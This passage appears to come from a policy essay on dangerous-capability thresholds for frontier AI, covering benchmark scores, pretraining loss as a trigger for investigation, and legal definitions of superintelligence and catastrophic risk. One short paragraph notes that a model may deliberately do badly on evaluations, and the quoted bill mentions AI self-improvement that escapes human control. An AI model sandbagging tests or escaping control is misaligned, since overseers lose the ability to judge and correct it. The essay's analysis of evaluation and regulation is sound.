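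Conversely, an AI could exceed every person on a perfectly invariant test of reasoning and still not help a novice much, because novices lack skill with laboratory equipment. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, that skill would be the bottleneck. Developers can test directly whether a model removes it, which takes fewer resources than simulating most of an attack.

Safety thresholds do need the relation between a test score and harm to stay the same from one model to the next, because developers usually substitute an easier test for the full simulation. Suppose a company finds that models scoring below 70% on a biology benchmark give novices no useful help. It may then approve a new model that scores 60%. If the new model can also control laboratory software or reason for much longer, that score may no longer mean it is safe. The losses of GPT-4o and o3 show how a new training method can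 change such a relation. The Frontier Model Forum says that new abilities such as extended reasoning may require separate assessments, even when a model looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks.

Low scores also need checking because a model may refuse to answer dangerous questions or deliberately do badly on the test. Neither shows that it lacks the ability, and a malicious user might find a way around the refusal.

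### Dangers that nobody listed

Separate thresholds protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. A company that tested only for biological, chemical and cyber threats could miss a new kind of danger. Companies do revise the dangers they track. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories.

The best argument for a general index is that a model far above all earlier models on a broad range of tests can probably do some things they could not, which gives evaluators a reason to look for new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about general knowledge benchmarks, which can reveal jumps in ability that specialised tests miss. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before most benchmarks are informative, so a sudden fall could prompt them to examine a model before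 they finish it.

Pachocki's data somewhat supports this use. Nobody knew beforehand that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at a loss of about 0.76. A rule requiring a full investigation after each 0.05 fall in loss would still have led evaluators to look at several points on the way down from 0.91, although they could not have predicted from the rule what they would find.

A general index works better as a trigger for investigation than as a ceiling, because a trigger can produce some false alarms as long as it catches dangerous models. An unnecessary investigation wastes time, but a missed danger may kill people. A model above the trigger would get a wide search for unlisted dangers, while one below it would still have to pass the tests for each listed danger, which model A in the example would fail.

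A general index might also give a warning when evaluators know the danger but have no good test for it. Pachocki argues that an AI does not have to exceed all human capabilities to be very dangerous, only enough of them, and that it becomes harder to tell how capable an AI is as it passes people in more areas. Tests for individual skills may then stop working because no expert can judge the answers. An index would at least show that the new model was well beyond the last one that evaluators understood. Its scores would have to be comparable between successive models, but it would not need a human score.

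### Superintelligence in legislation

Laws need definitions that a court can apply. The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, did define artificial superintelligence by comparison with people. As introduced, the bill listed three characteristics, all of which an AI must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad goals.
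- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might escape human control.

The second characteristic doesn't specify a reference group or how to count tasks, so an AI could meet the "most" threshold under one count and miss it under another. Suppose a government evaluator tests an AI on 20 tasks, including six kinds of mathematics, and it matches or exceeds people on 12 of them, including all six, so it qualifies with 60%. The company's lawyers could argue that the six kinds of mathematics are a single task. The AI would then succeed on seven tasks out of 15, or 47%, and no longer qualify.

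Requiring all three characteristics also leaves out some dangerous systems. An AI that was far better than any person at finding software flaws, but poor at most other things, would not be a superintelligence under this definition. Neither would one that exceeded people at everything but could work only for short periods under supervision. A legislator might reasonably want a definition this narrow if other parts of the law cover the remaining dangers.

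The bill's evaluation programme applied to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, whether or not they met the definition of superintelligence. That threshold is much easier to check than the definition, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. But Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that relied on this number alone would not have covered them.

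Caputo (2025) anticipated part of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that new laws on frontier AI mostly assumed that more advanced capabilities would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. A limit on pretraining loss would rest on much the same assumption. Loss is a better measure than computation in one respect, because it also reflects improvements in training efficiency, but neither captures what happens after pretraining.

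The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for AI models without comparing them with human intelligence in general. It refers to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators can also designate models below that level.

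California's law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law lists ways an AI could contribute to such an incident, including by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" still compares the AI with humans, but only on one kind of help, and a court could ask weapons experts to judge that help without having them decide whether the AI was more intelligent than they were.
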